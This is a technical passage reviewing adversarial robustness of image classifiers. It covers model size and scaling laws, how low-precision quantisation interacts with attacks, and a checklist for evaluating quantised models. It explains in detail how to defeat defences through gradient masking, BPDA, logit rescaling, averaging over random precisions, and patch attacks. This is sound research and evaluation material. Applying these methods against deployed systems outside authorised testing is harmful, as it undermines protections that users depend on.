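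*The Price of Robustness* (2026), which argues that stable classifiers need over-parameterisation, explains why the proof depends on isoperimetry. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for bounded quantities, also limits how far values stray from their average, but isoperimetry gives a stronger limit whenever L is below √(d/c), or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images if c is 1. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) looks for a version of the law that doesn't need this assumption.

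A further condition limits the size of the parameters, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole dataset. Bubeck and Sellke proved that this condition is necessary for three-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies the case they left open, two-layer networks with weights of any size.

The biggest uncertainty in applying the law is the value of d, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 100, nd would be only 5 million, and the law would hardly restrict even the network with 6 million parameters.

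Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, needs 1 to 10 million parameters, assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150. In the adversarial training experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The estimate is somewhat high, but closer than the rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

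Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the limit depends almost entirely on the size of the final network. Stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids the limit, which may be one reason early stopping helps against robust overfitting.

### Size without adversarial training

The law gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, but a trained network's constant can be far higher. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the minimum is about 2, yet the ordinarily trained version on RobustBench has 0.0% robust accuracy. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images and does nothing to keep the output steady when those images change slightly.

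Larger ordinary models cope better with milder disturbances. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, the average attack success rate fell from nearly 50% for a ResNet50 to under 15% for the largest version of DINOv2. But those attacks did not use the models' gradients.

Theorists have disagreed about whether extra width helps or harms. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, traced part of the disagreement to the size of the network and to the random weights with which training begins. They measured how much the output changes on average when an image moves to a random point nearby. For a network with L layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs, and a common choice of starting weights called He initialisation, this change is at most proportional to

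√(L³m/d) · exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d).

As the network gets wider, the square root initially makes the first term larger, and then the exponential shrinks it towards zero. Ignoring constants, the turning point is a width of L³/2, which is 32 for four layers and 500 for ten. Fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384, showed the same rise and fall.

Extra layers make the output less stable under He initialisation. Under LeCun initialisation, which starts with smaller weights, each extra layer multiplies the bound by about 0.71, but deep networks initialised this way are hard to train because the signal fades from layer to layer. All these results apply when the weights barely change during training. For two-layer networks whose weights change a lot, Zhu and colleagues found that more width always helped.

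They averaged over random directions, so their results do not establish what an attacker can do. The average change can be small even if the output changes sharply in a few directions.

### Wider networks need a heavier robust term

Adversarial training benefits from extra network width, but the usual settings lose some of that benefit. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) split robust accuracy into two requirements. The network must classify the unaltered image correctly, and no allowed perturbation may change its answer. They define perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether or not the answer is right.

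They trained 34-layer WideResNets of three different widths on CIFAR-10, using the TRADES loss, and attacked them with 20-step PGD. The first three rows below use β = 6, the value in the original TRADES paper. The last three use the best β for each width.

| Width factor | β | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
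| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At a fixed β, wider networks classified more unaltered images correctly but were less stable. From width 5 to width 10, these two effects cancelled out. The best β for the widest network was twice that for the narrowest. When each of the three networks used its best β, their stability was almost identical, at about 72%, so the widest network's higher accuracy on unaltered images also gave it higher robust accuracy.

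They attribute this to the local Lipschitz constant, which is measured only within the budget around an image and tends to grow with width. They proved an upper bound on it that grows with the square root of the width, for very wide networks whose weights change little in training. Measurements during adversarial training also showed larger values in wider networks.

Developers had usually chosen β on a small network and reused it on wide ones, because wide networks take so long to train. Wu and colleagues proposed keeping the ratio between the two loss terms fixed instead. The developer tunes β on a narrow network and records the ratio of the clean loss to the robust term at the end of training. While the wide network trains, the program adjusts β to keep the ratio near that value. For the widest network, this gave a β of 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.5%. It took 50 GPU-hours, compared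 with 192 for a manual search. Under AutoAttack, the method reached 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same design.

This advice applies to training on the 50,000 original images. With tens of millions of synthetic images, Wang and colleagues found β = 5 best for WideResNets, and Bartoldson and colleagues used the same value for networks up to ten times as large as the WideResNet-28-10. A developer who adds a lot of data should therefore tune β again.

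### Which layers to enlarge

The position of the extra parameters also matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, started from a WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage and gave all 125 combinations the same PGD training on CIFAR-10.

Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by up to six points. The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. The standard design had twice as many parameters and ranked 45th.

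Narrowing the last stage worked about as well and saved more parameters. Cutting its width factor from 10 to 4 left 17 million parameters and raised robust accuracy under PGD from about 52% to 55%. Removing the stage lowered robust accuracy by two points, so the network needs some capacity there. Measurements of the Lipschitz constant suggest why the last stage differs from the others. When Huang and colleagues narrowed it, the constant of the whole network fell, whereas narrowing the first stage lowered the constant only within that stage.

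They then scaled the narrowed design up and down:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.3 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
| 68 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

The first fourfold increase in size added more than three points of robust accuracy, but the next sixteenfold increase added little more than one. Under AutoAttack, the largest of these networks also beat a standard WideResNet of about the same size, by 1.6 points with the TRADES loss (53.46% against 51.83%) and by 0.6 points with 500,000 extra images (61.56% against 60.96%).

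Increasing network size helps more when there is more training data. RobustBench lists networks that Rebuffi and colleagues trained with a million synthetic images. A small PreActResNet-18 reaches 56.66% robust accuracy, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 60.73% and a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 64.20%. A deeper WideResNet-106-16 adds only 0.4 points, probably because the data or the length of training had become the limit.

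### A scaling law for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how these limits interact. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images per run. The images came from three generators, and running one for fewer steps gave seven levels of quality, with an FID between 1.65 and 35.5. With few exceptions, they trained a network on each image only once. The study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

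Their main formula predicts the loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E remains however large both numbers become, and it is higher when the images are worse. L is the TRADES loss, and a straight line fitted to the same experiments converts it into accuracy under a PGD attack:

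accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 · L.

For 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. The third term, E, makes up four-fifths of this loss, so most of it would remain however large the network and dataset became, if the images were still of this quality. The other two terms shrink slowly, since halving the first requires a network 18 times as large and halving the second requires 20 times as many images.

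Training a network of size N on a dataset of size D takes about 7,822 · N · D operations. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when N grows as the 0.48th power of that amount and D as the 0.52nd. With ten times as much computation, both the network and the dataset should therefore be about three times as large. Two other ways of fitting the data gave similar exponents for good images. For the worst images, one of them gave exponents of 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, because extra poor-quality images add less.

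### Smaller networks, trained on more images

According to the formula, the leading network of the time, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on training a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters. By their formula for cost, this budget allowed the smaller network to process about 340 million images, compared with 100 million for the larger one. The smaller network reached 71.59%, and because it is less than a third of the size, it also needs less than a third of the computation to classify each image.

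Their best result used more compute and came from a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It processed 500 million images in training, drawn from 300 million synthetic images and mixed with original photographs at a ratio of seven to one. Its robust accuracy was 73.71%, close to the figure in the worked example above, although AutoAttack usually gives a result about one point lower than the PGD attack used in the formula. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

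Someone who will use a network many times may want it even smaller than the formula recommends. Halving the recommended size and training on more images to make up for it takes only about 10% more computation.

### A ceiling near 90%

With an unlimited network and dataset and perfect images, the loss would fall to 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images of the quality available in 2024, the same calculation gives 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula that includes the worst images, and it gives a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. The exact ceiling therefore depends on the formula, and all these figures extrapolate far beyond the best measured result.

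Getting close to the ceiling would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation for their record network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. They conclude that further progress needs better training methods and architectures.

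Their runs covered only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They excluded most small networks trained on very large datasets from the fit because the smallest did worse than the formula predicted, though including them hardly changed the constants.

### Images that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence. The people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

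On average, the people did about 25% worse on the attacked images. Assuming they would have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the other 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had given a horse the features of a dog. The others were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and people's average accuracy is 96.46%.

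The human average is close to the predicted ceiling, but the study had only three participants, all of whom belonged to the research group and already knew CIFAR-10. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered images, so some of their mistakes came from images that were already difficult. AutoAttack designed every perturbation to fool the network rather than people, so the 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy.

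The list of invalid images also depends on the network, because AutoAttack produces different perturbations for each network. Earlier research found that perturbations made against robust networks fool people more often than those made against ordinary networks. As a defence improves, a larger share of its remaining failures may therefore be images that have really changed class. Even so, the study found 1,902 images that the network misclassified but that were still recognisable.

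### Results above 73.71%

The WideResNet-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, but a network outside the list had passed it. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with the TRADES loss and 50 million synthetic images. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The ViT-B/2 has about a third as many parameters as the WideResNet-70-16, and the ViT-L/2 has about as many.

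| Network | Passes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Switching to the larger network added 0.9 points, training the smaller one three times as long added 1.2, and the best result came from doing both. The ViT-L/2 scored 1.3 points higher than the WideResNet-94-16 after processing the same number of images, 500 million (10,000 passes of 50,000). The constants in the scaling formula therefore apply to WideResNets, and another architecture can do better at a similar scale.

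Vision transformers depend heavily on the synthetic images. In a shorter experiment with 1,000 passes, a ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% accuracy under PGD when trained on only the original photographs and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic.

MeanSparse adds a step to the trained WideResNet-94-16 that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, another apparent record, but gradient attacks that used BPDA to get past the added step lowered it to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

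*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that adversarial training is also more efficient for larger language models. It uses data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained spam classifiers built from Pythia language models of several sizes. The target was for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to change, to succeed no more than 10% of the time. Larger models reached this target with less computation relative to their original training, although each round of adversarial training took more. No model reached it after adversarial training with a weaker attack that inserts random pieces of text.

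## Low-precision weights and activations

Quantisation means storing or computing a network's weights and activations with few bits. Weights normally take 32 bits each. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and a one-bit weight has two and needs 32 times less memory than usual. Developers quantise networks mainly to run them on phones, cameras and microcontrollers. Some researchers have also proposed quantisation as a defence, because rounding discards small differences like those that make up an adversarial perturbation. Rounding alone has given little protection against attacks that take it into account, and coarse rounding can destroy the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

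### Four kinds of rounding

Developers round different things for different reasons:

- Quantising the input reduces the number of colour levels in an image before the network receives it. Xu and colleagues proposed this as a defence in 2017, as part of a method called feature squeezing.
- Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model, usually to 8-bit integers, and often its activations (the outputs of each layer) as well. Its purpose is cheaper deployment.
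- Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding while the network learns, so that the weights adapt to it. This allows lower precision, down to one bit. Most of the proposed defences work this way.
- 16-bit floating-point arithmetic makes graphics processors faster. It is too fine to work as a defence. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a perturbation of 8/255 spans some 64 steps and survives the rounding.

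### When rounding removes a disturbance

A common rule for rounding a number x between 0 and 1 to n bits is

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) / (2ⁿ − 1).

Two-bit quantisation rounds each activation to the nearest of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the edges between the bins are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Suppose an attack raises an activation from 0.40 to 0.42. Both values round to 1/3, so the change doesn't reach the next layer. If the attack raises another activation from 0.49 to 0.51, the value crosses the edge at 1/2 and the rounded result jumps from 1/3 to 2/3, which turns a change of 0.02 into one of 0.33, about 17 times as large.

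If the activations are spread evenly across the bins, these two effects balance. A shift of 0.02 pushes about 6% of values across a bin edge and moves each by 1/3, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding reduces the average disturbance only if most values lie well away from the edges.

Reducing the colour depth fails at the usual budget of 8/255 for the same reason. With 5 bits per colour, neighbouring levels are about 8.2 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255, so a perturbation of 8 can move almost every pixel value to the next level. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, tested feature squeezing with 5-bit colour and a filter that smooths each small group of pixels. On CIFAR-10 at this budget, an ordinary network had 2% accuracy under PGD with feature squeezing and 1% without it.

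### The straight-through estimator

Because a rounding step is flat inside each bin, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which stops training as well as PGD. Quantisation-aware training avoids this with the straight-through estimator, which works like BPDA and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. In code, it is often written as

y = x + stop_gradient(Q(x) − x),

where stop_gradient tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant. For x = 0.40, the forward pass gives 0.40 + (0.33 − 0.40) = 0.33, the rounded value. On the backward pass the derivative of y is 1.

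The program also keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. In a network with one-bit weights, a stored value of 0.02 counts as +1. If an update lowers it to −0.03, the network starts using −1. Many small updates can therefore add up to a change of sign, which would be impossible if the program stored only the rounded weights.

An attacker needs the same substitution. It provides a usable direction but not the true gradient, so an attack that uses it may still miss adversarial examples.

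### Binarised networks

A binarised network has weights and activations of only +1 or −1. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, expected such networks to resist attack because they are less linear than ordinary ones and harder to train. They binarised the hidden layers of small MNIST classifiers and attacked them with FGSM. They also made adversarial examples on a separate substitute network and tried them on the same classifiers. These are the results for the largest classifiers at a budget of 0.3, without adversarial training:

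| Network | Accuracy under white-box FGSM | Accuracy on substitute's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarised | 78% | 39% |
| Binarised, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The binarised network looked far more robust in the white-box test, but the substitute's examples fooled it more often even though they were made without access to its weights, which is a standard warning sign. Galloway and colleagues traced the effect to the size of the network's outputs. Because its weights are ±1 rather than small fractions, a binarised network computes large class scores, about four times the normal size in one case. Such large scores make the gradient of the loss nearly vanish, the problem that AutoAttack's ratio loss avoids. When a learned scaling factor brought the scores back to the normal range, the advantage under FGSM disappeared.

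They also suspected a kind of masking that rescaling does not remove, because the gradient of a binarised network changes abruptly from one point to the next. Some of their networks redrew one layer's weights at random on every pass. The smallest of these networks kept 71% accuracy after 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, which looks for small L2 perturbations, and 38% after 1,000. Full-precision networks had fallen to zero, and a binarised network without random weights kept 19%. Each step was computed on a different network, so averaging the gradient with EOT would have given the attack a steadier direction.

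Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found the same problem in larger networks on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy, while one with binary weights had 27%. A VGG-16, an older convolutional design, had 78% with binary weights and activations. Repeating the attack from 20 random starts reduced these figures to 18% and 59%, which still seem high for networks without adversarial training. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary network lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did, and running PGD for more steps did not make it more effective.

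They repaired the attack by multiplying all class scores by a positive number β before computing the loss. This does not change which class wins. It does change the gradient, which becomes

β · (p(β) − y) · J,

where p(β) is the list of class probabilities after rescaling, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J describes how the original scores respond to each pixel value. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 20. The wrong class then has a probability of about two in a billion, and p − y is almost zero. With β = 0.1 the lead shrinks to 2, the wrong class has a probability of 12%, and the attack has a gradient to follow. A β too close to zero makes the whole product vanish again. Gupta and Ajanthan gave two ways to choose a value in between, and their rescaled attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

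### Weights, activations and attacks without gradients

Rounding activations disturbs attacks much more than rounding weights. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with one to four bits and ran five attacks on each. Rounding only the weights gave no visible protection. A network with binary weights and activations kept 66% accuracy under BIM, a version of PGD that starts from the unaltered image, compared with 7% for the full-precision network. It kept 11% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, though that attack has no fixed budget and made larger changes. SPSA, which estimates the gradient from noisy samples of the output, used the same budget as BIM and reduced the binarised network's accuracy to 16%. With two to four bits, SPSA reduced accuracy to zero. Binarisation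 also lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 79%.

An attack that uses only outputs can also fail on a rounded network. ZOO estimates each slope by changing one pixel value slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs. If every activation stays in its bin, the outputs are identical and the estimated slope is zero, but if one crosses an edge, the estimate is very large. Under ZOO, the 2-bit network kept 83% accuracy, while the full-precision network fell to 0%. A tester who used ZOO as the only gradient-free check would therefore have wrongly confirmed that the 2-bit network was robust. SPSA works better because its method of estimating slopes suits noisy functions.

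Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that rounding weights alone did affect accuracy under attack. In an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units, using fewer bits lowered accuracy under very weak FGSM attacks and raised it under stronger ones, with the crossover at a perturbation size of about 0.01. Their geometric model gives a possible explanation. It assumes that each extra bit lets the network draw its boundaries twice as finely, which halves the average distance from an image to the nearest boundary. However, they tested only a one-step attack, and they say gradient masking may have caused some of the results.

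The choice of activation function can create the illusion by itself. Rakin and colleagues (2018) combined adversarial training with low-precision activations based on tanh, a smooth function that flattens out for large inputs. Lin and colleagues rebuilt this defence with two bits and compared it with a network that used ReLU6, which keeps values between 0 and 6 and clips the rest:

| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
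|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

With tanh, the network was more accurate under the white-box attack than on adversarial examples generated from another network, which again suggests gradient masking. The white-box attack was the stronger of the two with ReLU6, as is normal, and the gain in robustness disappeared.

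### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues also tried to make rounding work as a defence. They first measured how ordinary quantisation affects a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The attack is FGSM at 8/255, and the last column shows the same network with their remedy:

| Activation precision | Clean accuracy, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
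| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

Ordinary rounding to 5 bits barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs but lowered accuracy under attack by nine points, so testing only on clean inputs would not have revealed the loss.

The cause is that each layer can amplify a small perturbation. If each of 28 layers magnified it by a factor of 1.2, it would grow about 165-fold. By the later layers, many values have moved far enough to cross into a different rounding bin, and rounding then increases the difference. When Lin and colleagues rounded the first layer's activations to 3 bits, the activations of clean and attacked images moved closer together for perturbation budgets up to about 3/255 and further apart for larger ones.

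Their remedy, Defensive Quantization, keeps the Lipschitz constant of every layer near 1, so that a disturbance stays small enough for rounding to remove. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖².

The sum runs over the layers, W is a layer's weight matrix, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If WᵀW equals I, multiplying by W preserves the length of every vector, so the layer cannot magnify a disturbance.

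The best result, 51.8% at 5 bits, is 12.5 points above the ordinary full-precision network's 39.3%. Most of that gain comes from the penalty, which on its own raised the full-precision network to 49.1%. Quantisation added at most 2.7 points.

All these figures come from a one-step attack. The PGD results at the same budget, with one-bit activations in the defended networks, are much less favourable:

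| Training | White-box PGD | PGD transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 64% |
| Ordinary, with Defensive Quantization | 4% | 50% |
| PGD training | 44% | 83% |
| PGD training, with Defensive Quantization | 50% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, the defended network failed on 96% of the images and was more vulnerable than before to transferred examples. The method added six points when combined with adversarial training, but that comparison changed the penalty and the precision together, so it cannot show whether rounding contributed. The attack was also fairly weak, because it took ten steps of 1/255 in a range 16/255 wide and could not reach the opposite limit from many random starts. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, tried to reproduce Defensive Quantization, got worse results than its designers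 reported, and found that the penalty takes too much computation in deep, wide networks.

### Voting across precisions: EMPIR

An attack made for a network at one precision often fails against a network at another, so combining networks of different precisions may improve robustness. EMPIR (Sen and colleagues, 2020) takes the majority vote of three networks: one at full precision, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both. Sen and colleagues reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual budget.

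Tramèr and colleagues expected the rounding to mask the gradient, but the designers' code already contained a BPDA-style substitute for it. They therefore tried the simplest objective they could think of. They averaged the three networks' probabilities for each class,

f̂(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x)) / 3,

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the loss of this average. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 1.5%. The objective was not even well matched to the defence, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks and the average also rewards progress on the third. The attack succeeded anyway, so they saw no need to refine it.

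### Switching precision at random

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *2-in-1 Accelerator*, use one network at many precisions and keep the attacker guessing which will be active. Their Random Precision Switch works as follows:

1. For each training batch, the program picks a precision at random from a fixed set.
2. It quantises the network to that precision, generates adversarial examples with seven steps of PGD and updates the weights.
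3. It keeps separate normalisation statistics, which rescale the activations, for each precision. This makes the versions of the network differ more.
4. In use, the program again picks a precision at random for each input.

The idea rests on a transfer experiment in which Fu and colleagues made adversarial examples for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 at one precision and tested them at the same or a different precision. Robust accuracy was worse than usual when the two precisions were low and matched, but the attack often failed when they differed. Averaged over all precisions, accuracy was higher than the full-precision model's 51.2%, and the whole method improved robust accuracy by up to 24 points. The advantage therefore comes from cases where the attacker prepared for the wrong precision.

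An attacker who knows the set of possible precisions can average the gradient over all of them. EOT usually estimates such an average from samples, but with eight precisions the attacker can compute it exactly from eight gradients. The transfer experiment used only one precision per attack, so it does not show whether random switching withstands this averaged attack. Any claimed gain needs to be tested against it before it counts as robustness.

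There are reasons for caution. An attack that averaged across three precisions defeated EMPIR, although EMPIR's networks had no adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from another of their case studies that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that does not depend on it in a principled way. The attacker also benefits from trying repeatedly. If an altered image fools the network at 40% of the precisions, and the precision is chosen at random each time, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.6³, or about 22%.

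### Patches and failed transfer

A patch attack covers a small part of the image with a visible pattern. The attacker may change the pixels there freely and cannot touch the others, so the usual ε does not apply. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches on full-precision networks and applied them to versions of the same networks trained at lower precision. On CIFAR-10, the patches were 6 pixels wide and covered 3.5% of the image. The attack succeeded at these rates:

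| Network | 32 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 99.3% | 66.3% | 63.6% | 56.3% |

The 43-point fall in attack success in the ImageNet row may not be evidence that quantisation helps, because the attacker made the patches for a different network. A patch may fail on the 2-bit network because that network resists patches, or because it has different weaknesses. To tell which, a tester has to make new patches on the 2-bit network itself, using the straight-through estimator. If success returns to 99%, the fall occurred only because the original patches didn't transfer.

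Gradient measurements suggest that failed transfer plays a large part. The researchers compared the gradients of the full-precision and quantised networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.28 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 5 bits for patches, and fell as low as 0.08 at 2 bits for ordinary pixel perturbations. An attacker who follows the full-precision gradient therefore moves in a largely unrelated direction. Bernhard and colleagues had already given misaligned gradients as one reason for poor transfer between precisions. Another reason is that rounding can map the clean and attacked values to the same bin.

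*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) tested a random-precision defence related to Fu's. Patches succeeded against it 88% of the time at 32 bits and 76% at 2 bits, about as often as against undefended networks in the paper's other tests. The paper's own method, which trains the network on patches generated at varying precisions, reduced these rates to 29% and 19% respectively. The 2024 study suggests that such gains come from training. At full precision, larger patches fooled a ResNet-20 87% of the time after ordinary training, 44% after PGD training and 21% after training on varied patches.

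### Quantising a robust model for deployment

A developer with an adversarially trained network usually wants to make it smaller without losing what the training achieved. The worst documented loss comes from Song and colleagues, who rounded the weights of a finished CIFAR-10 network to 3 bits:

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | PGD before | PGD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
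| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |

The robust network lost more than the ordinary one, and most of its failures after rounding had nothing to do with an attacker. For a single layer with weights W, input x, rounding error ΔW and perturbation Δx, the change in the output is

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx.

Adversarial training limits the effect of the first term, which comes from the attack. The second term comes from rounding and is present even on clean images. Song and colleagues measured how much ΔW could magnify an input. In the last layer of the adversarially trained network, the factor was above 2, larger than in the other networks they compared.

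Three bits is an extreme setting. For weights between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are 0.29 apart with 3 bits and 0.008 apart with 8 bits, so the 3-bit gaps are about 36 times as wide. The result is a reason for caution about coarse rounding, but it can't be used to predict how much harm 8-bit deployment will do. Rounding to 8 bits can still lower the clean accuracy of small models.

Reviews of recent work disagree about whether low precision makes networks more or less robust. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes a study by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks did, but the study used existing attacks without adapting them. *Recti-Q* (2026) cites evidence that quantisation can make networks more vulnerable, and notes that methods for preserving robustness usually need the full training data and compute-intensive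 retraining.

If the training data is still available, a network can be trained with rounding and adversarial examples together. In the ReLU6 experiment, a 2-bit network trained this way had 48.9% accuracy under PGD, 1.6 points below full precision, though its clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower. Galloway and colleagues found that large PGD-trained binarised networks matched full precision on MNIST, while smaller ones did much worse. Song and colleagues report that the combination did worse than adversarial training alone, but give no figures.

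The 2025 patch study also compares rounding during training with rounding afterwards, using 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.03. Under this attack, its adversarially trained network had 74.5% accuracy at full precision, 68.6% with rounding during training and 62.9% with rounding afterwards. That order is plausible, but the accuracies are implausibly high. The full-precision network's accuracy was less than four points lower under attack than on clean images, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually leaves a gap of about 30 points. The attack was probably weak or hindered by gradient masking.

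A developer can find out what rounding has done to a particular model by measuring it before and after:

1. Record the clean accuracy of the full-precision model and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, image by image.
2. Quantise the model exactly as the device will run it, including the activations, and measure clean accuracy again. Images that it now misclassifies without an attack are losses from rounding.
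3. Attack the quantised model itself. Use real rounding on the forward pass, the straight-through estimator on the backward pass, and several random starts.
4. Repeat the attack with the class scores multiplied by several values of β. If the result changes by more than a few points, the original attack had a masked gradient.
5. Run Square Attack from many starting points, or SPSA, but do not rely on ZOO.
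6. Test the adversarial examples from the full-precision model on the quantised one. If they do more damage than the attack in step 3, that attack is inadequate.
7. Count an image as correct only if it survives every test, and compare the total with the figure from step 1.

A rise in robust accuracy after quantisation is a reason to test the network with a better attack. Song and colleagues, for example, retrained their network to tolerate rounding and passed some of its weights through a curved function that they describe as a form of gradient masking. The 3-bit version was 86.9% accurate under PGD but only 23.1% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

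If robust accuracy falls, the easiest remedy is to use more bits where rounding does the most harm. Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers of their networks at full precision, as is common in low-precision training. If that is not enough, the developer has to resume adversarial training with rounding applied and generate each perturbation against the quantised network.

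## k-winners-take-all activations

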